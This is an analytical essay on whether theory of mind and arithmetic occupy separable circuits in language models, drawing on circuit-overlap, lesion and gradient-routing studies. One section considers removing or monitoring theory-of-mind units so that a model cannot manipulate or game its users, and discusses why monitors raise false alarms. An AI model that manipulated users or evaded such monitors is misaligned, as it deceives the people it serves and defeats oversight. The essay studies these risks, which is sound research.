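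Entity Tracking overlapped most with indirect object identification and Colored Objects, while Greater-Than grouped with the formal tasks of verb agreement, invented plurals and "never" versus "ever", so the two are not close by that measure. When measured by faithfulness, both grouped with the functional tasks. The researchers discuss medians for groups of tasks, not this pair, so the figure of 0.14 for functional tasks is only a rough guide to transfer in either direction. They do remark that the Entity Tracking circuit performs other tasks less well than its size might suggest, which makes strong transfer from Entity Tracking to Greater-Than less likely. They make no similar remark about the Greater-Than circuit.

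Even a precise figure would be weak evidence about theory of mind and mathematical reasoning, because the two tasks are poor stand-ins for them. In the Entity Tracking example, nothing moves, and there is no character who could have a belief about the boxes. OLMo answered only 42% of the Entity Tracking questions correctly, so its circuit may not be a working entity-tracking mechanism. Greater-Than requires the model to prefer larger two-digit numbers to smaller ones, which involves no calculation.

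The researchers also found a circuit in Llama-3-8B for arithmetic problems written without words, such as 25 + 3. It did not overlap especially with the circuit for Greater-Than or any other task. If two tasks about numbers can differ this much, comparing Greater-Than with Entity Tracking can't predict how sums would compare with Julia's story.

### Sums in digits and sums in words

Kisako and colleagues study arithmetic itself, using tasks that separate calculation from the form in which a problem appears. They tested three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on ten tasks, with 500 pairs of inputs per task. One task was calculating expressions in digits, such as 2 × 1 + 3, and another was calculating them in words, such as "two times one plus three". Two more required converting an expression from digits to words or back without calculating it. In the expression-parsing task, the model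 had to say which part of an expression such as 6 + 2 × 5 to calculate first. The other five were school word problems and four language tasks: verb agreement, gendered pronouns, word categories, and sentence parsing, in which the model had to find the head of the smallest phrase.

The table shows how much of each task a circuit with 2.5% of a model's edges recovers, using published scores averaged over the five models. Each row is a circuit, and each column is a task it is tested on.

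| Circuit for | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Word problems | Copying into words | Expression parsing | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Sums in words | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Word problems | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Copying into words | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
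| Expression parsing | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.46 | −0.07 |
| Verb agreement | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 1.19 |

The clearest result is that the circuits for sums in digits and sums in words are almost interchangeable. The circuit for sums in words has a recovery of 0.52 on sums in digits, nearly as high as the digit circuit's own. The two circuits also have a relatively high overlap, measured by intersection over union (IoU). The symbols in the prompt therefore don't determine the circuit, which counts against the worry that an "arithmetic" circuit only reads digits.

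Arithmetic circuits are almost useless for verb agreement, but the separation in the other direction is less complete than the researchers' conclusion suggests. The verb-agreement circuit recovers 0.22 of the sums written in digits, about two-fifths of what the arithmetic circuit recovers. The circuits for pronouns and word categories recover 0.20 and 0.22. Since these three language tasks are quite different, the similar scores probably reflect parts that nearly every task needs, such as the feed-forward backbone. Kisako and colleagues do not report results for a random circuit of the same size, which would have helped to check this.

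The fixed size is also too small for arithmetic, since the circuit for sums recovers only 0.56 of its own task. The researchers repeated the comparison with circuits of 5%, and then with circuits just large enough to recover 0.85 of their own task. In Qwen3-8B, the example they present in detail, arithmetic and language stayed separate at 5% and separated more clearly with the adaptive size. The adaptive size also weakened the copying circuits' surprising ability to do sums, probably because those circuits need far fewer edges to reach 0.85 and the fixed size had included unnecessary ones.

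The result for expression parsing deserves more caution. Kisako and colleagues report that the circuits for sums and for parsing an expression can't fully perform each other's task, and they suggest that models may solve 6 + 2 × 5 without first deciding which part to calculate. This fits the heuristic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found. But the expression-parsing circuit recovers only 0.46 of its own task, and eight of the other nine circuits recover between 0.35 and 0.39 of it, including all those for pronouns, verbs and word categories. The score hardly distinguishes between circuits, perhaps because it depends only on the first token of the answer, "2" or "6". When the researchers scored the whole answer in Qwen3-8B, most of the language circuits did worse. The exception in the original scores is the sentence-parsing circuit, which recovers only 0.09 of expression parsing. This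 is good evidence that models don't parse sentences and formulas with a common circuit.

The five models grouped the tasks in broadly similar ways, but some agreed more closely than others. The groupings from Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-2B were almost identical, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. The grouping from Llama-3.1-8B, the closest of the five to the models in the lesion experiments, correlated only 0.45 to 0.59 with the others.

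In *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025), Kisako and colleagues had already studied the separation of language and arithmetic, using linear classifiers and tests of how well a model's internal representations divide into clusters. Hanna and colleagues object that this work includes no causal analysis. A classifier might tell a sum from a sentence by a difference that the model never uses when it answers. The circuit study improves on this by measuring what the model can do with only some of its edges intact.

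### What word-problem circuits leave out

The word-problem results look relevant to ToM because word problems resemble belief stories more than other kinds of mathematics do. The circuit for word problems recovers 0.52 of the sums written in digits, and the circuit for those sums recovers 0.64 of the word problems. This overlap may not mean that word problems are mostly arithmetic with a story around it.

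This conclusion is unsafe because Kisako and colleagues paired problems that differed only in their numbers. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day in one version and 10 in the other, for example. Heads that carry the numbers would score high, but components that determine who has the eggs would behave almost identically in both versions and score near zero. Those components are the most likely to matter for Julia's story too. A pair of problems that differed in who gave eggs to whom would be more likely to reveal them.

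The models were also bad at the word problems, with accuracies from 11% in Llama-3.1-8B to 37% in the two larger Qwen models. Faithfulness can still be high because it measures only how strongly a model favours one answer over another. The circuit for copying expressions into words, which requires no calculation, has a faithfulness of 0.62 on the word problems, almost as high as the circuit for sums. Much of what these circuits share may therefore be the handling of numbers. Kisako and colleagues warn that the low accuracy weakens any conclusion about mathematical reasoning as opposed to arithmetic.

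### Why separation from grammar says little about theory of mind

Two tasks can both be separate from language and still overlap with each other. So even if arithmetic is separate from language in these models and ToM is separate from language in people, it does not follow that ToM and arithmetic are probably separate in models. That inference also assumes that what holds for people holds for models.

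In the scores above, the circuits for sums in digits and for word problems recover little of the model's performance on verb agreement (0.02 and 0.04), but each recovers much of the performance on the other's task. The expression-parsing circuit also fails at verb agreement (−0.07), but it recovers none of the performance on word problems. A circuit's failure at verb agreement therefore doesn't show whether it can do another circuit's task, and the same would be true of a false-belief circuit.

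The language tasks are also a poor substitute for ToM. To choose "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", the model has to read one short phrase and pick between two verb forms. Julia's story requires the model to follow several events, work out which of them she saw, and suppress the van's actual location. An arithmetic circuit that can't choose the right verb might still contain edges that fetch a stored value or suppress a competing answer. Neither study tests arithmetic circuits on a task that combines these operations with tracking someone's point of view.

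### When different edges do the same work

Kisako and colleagues caution against reading too much into a low IoU, for a reason like the one in the worked example. Some pairs of tasks in their study have circuits with few edges in common but fairly high cross-task faithfulness. They suggest that a small set of edges may account for much of the performance on several tasks. If ToM and arithmetic both depended on such a set, their circuits could have an IoU near 0.05, and lesioning the few shared edges might still ruin performance on both.

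Cross-task faithfulness would detect this kind of sharing but, like a lesion, would miss an operation that the model had learned separately in two places. The test applies one task's list of edges to another task, so it can't show whether different edges perform the same step. Suppose the model used one set of heads to look up Julia's belief and another to look up the value of x. Keeping only the belief circuit intact would leave corrupted values on the other heads' edges, and the model would fail the algebra question. IoU and faithfulness would both be low, even though both sets of heads used the same mechanism.

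Models may well carry the same mechanism in different components. Circuits for variants of a single task overlap little, which suggests that a model can do similar work along different routes, although some of the difference may come from errors in estimating edge scores. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examines whether circuits for one task that differ in structure also differ in function. It warns that evaluating circuits at the level of the sending components makes them look more accurate than they are.

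For ToM and mathematics, high cross-task faithfulness in both directions would be fairly strong evidence of shared parts if circuits for unrelated tasks scored much lower. Low faithfulness would be evidence that the model uses different parts, but those parts could still do the same thing. To find out, researchers would have to trace the steps inside each circuit, as Prakash and colleagues did for beliefs, and compare the steps.

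## What the answer implies for treating capabilities as modules

Some researchers want a model that is good at technical work but poor at manipulating people. In a talk on *Gradient Routing* published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that a model trained to help with machine-learning research may also learn to model human psychology, and that he or she would like it to help without thinking about how to game its users. If ToM and mathematics depended on separate units, developers could perhaps delete the ToM units and keep the mathematical skill.

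ToM isn't the same as manipulation, though. *Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes predicting what someone thinks from adapting one's own behaviour to that prediction, and false-belief tests measure only the prediction. The prediction also has harmless uses. For example, a mathematics tutor has to work out that a pupil thinks −3 × −2 is −6 before correcting the mistake. Even if removing ToM left the model's own calculations intact, it would therefore make the model a worse mathematics teacher.

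### Four practices under three answers

The table shows what to expect from four common practices if ToM and mathematics have separate units, share only some units, or are distributed.

| Practice | Separate | Partly shared | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming units after an ability | "ToM units" is accurate | Accurate for some units; others need a name for what they do, such as binding | No small set deserves the name |
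| Removing ToM but keeping mathematics | Works | Leaves some ToM or costs some mathematics | Small deletions do little, and large ones damage everything |
| Watching a few units for signs of ToM | Works if they are active whenever the model uses ToM | False alarms on some mathematics | Requires a classifier that reads many units |
| Inferring ToM from mathematics scores | Unreliable | Reliable only where a shared step limits both | Reliable only as far as both reflect overall quality |

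The effects of removing an ability are hardest to judge when it shares only some of its units with another ability. Suppose theory of mind (ToM) depends on 1,000 units, and mathematics needs 200 of them. Deleting the other 800 spares mathematics but may leave the model with some ToM. Deleting all 1,000 harms both. If the 200 shared units keep track of which value belongs to which name, a developer who tests only sums like 37 + 48 will miss the damage, because those sums contain no names.

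Monitoring a capability depends less on separate units than removing it does, because a unit can be a good indicator of something even if the model doesn't need that unit. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) found 229 neurons that were good at detecting German text at some point in training. Replacing most of their activations with average values had no noticeable effect on how well the model predicted German or English. A monitor could still use such neurons, but it might stop working after further training, since the model could go on producing German without them.

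Shared units would also cause false alarms in a monitor for manipulation. Suppose the monitor responds to 90% of manipulative conversations and to 10% of others, including many with word problems. If one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, the monitor will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. Separate ToM units would remove the false alarms on mathematics but not those on ordinary tutoring.

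Inferring one ability from tests of another is risky even within the social domain. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) found that open-weight models had improved at reading comprehension but that their ToM accuracy fell as the tasks got harder, and concluded that they lacked the abilities needed for manipulative or scheming reasoning. That may not follow, because a model could repeat persuasive tactics from its training text without working out what anyone believes. Test scores can also overstate an ability. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) warns that developers of closed models may keep training on new test items, so scores can rise while the underlying computation stays the same.

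### Near-decomposability

Two abilities can also interact weakly without being fully separate. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called systems with weakly interacting parts nearly decomposable. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room will be almost equally warm after a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run and depends on the other rooms only in aggregate in the long run. Once the cubicles in each room have equalized, one temperature per room is enough to describe the building.

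Simon represents the building as a matrix whose entry $r_{ij}$ is the rate at which heat flows between cubicles $i$ and $j$ per degree of difference. If the cubicles are grouped by room, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is below some small number $\varepsilon$. Lesion experiments can produce a similar matrix whose entries measure damage instead of heat flow. The pattern in the matrix carries over to models, but Simon's results about behaviour over time don't, because a model answering a question has no obvious counterpart to his hours and days.

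To measure it, researchers would lesion each set of units and calculate D for every test, where D is the share of above-chance accuracy that the lesion removes. The numbers below are invented.

| Lesioned units | ToM | Mathematics | Entity tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToM | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

In the four cells for ToM and mathematics, the average loss is 0.65 on the diagonal and 0.065 off it, a ratio of 10 to 1. This would be good evidence of near-decomposability if the off-diagonal losses were reliably above zero and the pattern held for lesions of several sizes. If the off-diagonal losses were indistinguishable from zero, the abilities would look fully separate.

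The entity-tracking row complicates this, because lesioning those units harms every capability. Simon met the same difficulty in economics, where most prices depend mainly on a few others but consumption is strongly linked to most parts of the economy. He treated consumption as a special case. In the invented model, deleting the ToM units would remove only 5% of the above-chance accuracy in mathematics, but it would leave 40% of the above-chance accuracy in ToM. To reduce ToM much further, a developer might have to delete entity-tracking units too, which would harm mathematics far more.

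### Languages, school subjects and code

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, measured a damage matrix of this kind, though not for ToM. They studied feed-forward neurons in three instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each neuron $n$ and domain $d$, they calculated

$$\sigma_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'} M_{d',n}}$$

where $M_{d,n}$ is the neuron's average absolute activation on texts from that domain. With four domains, a neuron that averages 0.9 on code and 0.2 on each of the others has a share of 0.6 for code. The researchers excluded neurons that are extremely active on everything, zeroed the 2% most selective for each domain, and compared the damage with that from random neurons.

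When the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and code, the matrix was almost perfectly diagonal. Zeroing a domain's neurons raised the model's prediction loss on that domain by an average of 1.82 to 3.37 nats, depending on the model, and the average effect on other domains was close to zero. A rise of 3.37 nats means the model's typical probability for the right token falls to about 1/29 of its original value.

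When the domains were four groups of school and academic subjects, no neuron had a share above 0.6, but a simple classifier could still identify the subject from the model's activations more than 85% of the time. A monitor could therefore recognise a subject that a developer couldn't cleanly remove from the model.

The damage matrix for subjects is harder to interpret. The researchers call it flat, but they report average accuracy losses of 0.121 to 0.181 on the targeted subject and 0.031 to 0.076 on others. They also report that the ratio of targeted to other losses is at most 2.4 in every model, although even the smallest targeted loss is 3.9 times the smallest loss elsewhere. If the reported losses are right, the subjects look weakly separated, which is closer to near-decomposability than to a flat matrix.

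Armstrong and colleagues also tested mathematics. The table gives the change in GSM8K accuracy, in percentage points, relative to zeroing random neurons.

| Neurons zeroed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | −17.3 | −24.0 | −16.0 |
| English | +1.3 | −13.3 | −2.0 |
| Spanish | −4.0 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| Chinese | −1.3 | −10.0 | +0.7 |

Every published score is a multiple of 1/150, so the test probably had 150 problems, and differences of less than about 10 points could easily be chance. Lesioning the code neurons lowered the score by more than that in all three models, so a developer who removed coding ability to prevent cyberattacks would probably lose some mathematical ability too. This may be because the code neurons do arithmetic, or because they handle digits and symbols that appear in both code and mathematics. Testing the models on bare sums and ToM stories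 after the same lesion would help distinguish these explanations.

Armstrong and colleagues think that a domain gets its own neurons only when its training text uses different tokens from other text. If so, sums written without words might have their own neurons, while word problems and false-belief stories would be harder to separate because both are in ordinary English.

### Training an ability into chosen parameters

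With gradient routing, developers choose in advance where a model will store what it learns from certain data, instead of relying on whatever organisation the model learns on its own. Ordinary training uses gradients to decide how to change each weight after each batch of text. *Gradient Routing* (2024) multiplies these gradients by a mask that depends on the text, usually 1 to allow a change and 0 to block it. Suppose a biology article would normally change weight A by 0.03 and weight B by 0.02. With a mask of 0 for A and 1 for B, only B changes. If this happens with every biology article, the model has to store what it learns from them in weights like B. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero.

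Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a version of this method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each block for biology. Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, they switched those weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles, which might contain unlabelled biology, could change any weight. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda on these methods, reports that occasionally training without the reserved part reduces the harm from deleting it.

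The method works even when many labels are missing. Once the reserved weights have specialised, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to change them more than other text does. In a smaller experiment that removed Spanish from a bilingual model, the rest of the model learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as it would have from 965,000 (about 0.7% as many) in ordinary training.

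*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module to each feed-forward layer for every restricted subject. In the main experiment, training on a virology paper always updates the virology module and updates the shared weights half the time. General text occasionally passes through a random module, so that the model works with or without it. The developer can then give a vetted laboratory the model with the virology module and everyone else the model without it. With four modules, one training run produces 16 possible combinations.

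Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, extended the idea to about 6 million Wikipedia articles. All articles use the same 500 neurons in each feed-forward layer, and each also activates its own random selection of 100 from a pool of 8,000. On average, two articles have about one of their 100 in common. A fact found in a single article tends to be stored in that article's own selection, because fewer other articles interfere with those neurons, while a fact found in many articles is stored in the 500 neurons that all articles use.

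### What the models lost and could relearn

The table summarises what happened when the researchers deleted or switched off the reserved parts.

| Experiment | Removed | Other losses | Resistance to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | General knowledge, equivalent to about 5% of training compute; some medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 350 steps to recover, against 50 for a method applied after training |
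| Roland and colleagues, 26 million parameters | Topics in children's stories | Slight loss on other topics | Score rose from 0.77 to 0.86, against 0.84 to 0.98 for a method applied after training |
| Roland and colleagues, 50 million to 5 billion parameters | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language, Lisp | Little loss on general text | Similar to a model that never saw the data |
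| Ghosal and colleagues, single articles | Facts unique to the article | Facts shared with other articles survived | Not the focus of this experiment |
| Ghosal and colleagues, Harry Potter | Knowledge of the books | General benchmark scores matched an ordinary model's | Resisted an attack that reversed ordinary unlearning in under 10 steps |

Retraining is an important test of whether an ability has been removed, because many methods that alter a finished model only suppress it. In the biology experiment, recovery took about 92 million tokens of biology text, roughly two-thirds of the amount in the original training data. A model trained from the start without biology and related subjects needed just as much. Anyone with enough data can therefore restore the ability, but they have to teach it almost from scratch.

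In Roland and colleagues' work, a score of 0.77 means that, without the module, the model predicted stories on the removed topic as well as an ordinary model did after 77% of its training. A model predicts a story about aliens mostly from its knowledge of general English, which remains after the module is removed. A separate model trained without those stories scored almost the same, 0.78. The gap between removed and retained subjects widened in larger models, although Roland and colleagues note that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Anthropic researchers collaborated on the work, but the company had not applied the method to its production models when the work was published in July 2026.

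None of these experiments removed ToM or mathematics, and none reported testing ToM after a removal. *Math Neurosurgery* did remove mathematics, but from a finished model, and it did not test ToM either. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, ToM scores barely changed after a removal, but the researchers had disabled a safety mechanism rather than mathematics.

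### Why theory of mind would be harder to isolate

Researchers can collect virology papers from a scientific repository, but no repository contains all the text from which a model learns ToM. Novels, court reports, emails and some word problems all describe people with mistaken beliefs. Gradient routing handles missing labels well when they are missing at random. In one test, Roland and colleagues removed half the labels, and their model scored 0.60 on the restricted subjects, compared with 0.85 for a model trained without the labelled texts. ToM labels would probably not be missing at random, because a classifier might find every story like Julia's and miss the negotiation in a business report.

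Sorting text automatically may not help much either. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) groups training texts by meaning before routing them to different blocks of parameters. These groups will probably follow topics, so a story about a nurse's mistaken belief might be grouped with medical texts. The method of Ghosal and colleagues would keep ToM because it stores whatever many sources have in common in the shared neurons, where both ToM and arithmetic would presumably end up. Deleting the neurons for one novel would remove its plot but not the ability to follow what its characters believe. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, move facts out of the model into a database, which suits facts such as the capital of France better than a skill like ToM.

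Keeping only the parts of a model needed for mathematics may be more practical than deleting ToM. Ai2's *EMO* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model, comes close to its full performance on a given task with only 12.5% of its experts, and Ai2 mentions mathematical reasoning as a capability users might want by itself. A developer could release only the experts needed for mathematics. But those experts may also suffice for ToM, so the developer would have to test the smaller model on false-belief stories. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a restricted capability from a desired one when the two overlap heavily.

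### Shared damage and missing modules

Lesions chosen for ToM and for mathematics can overlap, and each can harm both abilities, even if the model has no single general reasoning faculty. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), disabling three neurons out of more than 1.1 billion in a 72-billion-parameter model destroyed its ability to predict text, and similar lesions in three models of about 70 billion parameters made them fail seven varied benchmarks. Two lesions that both included those three neurons would overlap and ruin both abilities, but the neurons would hardly be a reasoning faculty. Grammar and reading controls would reveal such a case because the lesions would harm those abilities too.

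Even when the damage is confined to reasoning, overlap between pairs of tasks doesn't imply that all of them share something. Suppose false-belief stories need units 1 and 2, word problems need units 2 and 3, and bare sums need units 3 and 4. Stories and word problems share unit 2, and word problems and sums share unit 3, but stories and sums share none. A fourth task that needs units 4 and 1 would overlap with both sums and stories, connecting the tasks in a ring, but there would still be no unit that all four need.

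The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failed search that a model has no separate parts for ToM and mathematics. The localizers that Jamaa and colleagues used may have been too weak to find them. The parts may also not be individual units. Suppose a model stores a belief signal $b$ and a number signal $m$ across two units:

$$u_1 = b + m, \qquad u_2 = b - m$$

Later layers recover the belief from the sum, $u_1 + u_2 = 2b$, and the number from the difference, $u_1 - u_2 = 2m$. Zeroing $u_1$ leaves a sum of $b - m$ and a difference of $m - b$, so it corrupts both signals, and so does zeroing $u_2$. A researcher who lesioned one unit at a time would conclude that the two abilities share everything. But the signals are separate, even though each unit carries both. Setting the units to $m$ and $-m$ makes the sum zero and leaves the difference at $2m$, which removes the belief and preserves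 the number.

Simon observed that how simple a structure looks depends on how we describe it. A damage matrix with an entry for every unit might show no pattern even if the model's directions are nearly decomposable. Researchers would therefore have to lesion directions as well as units before concluding that ToM and mathematics cannot be separated. Even if an ordinary model had no separable parts for them, researchers might still be able to train another model that does, as they did in the experiments with biology and virology, which are easier to label.
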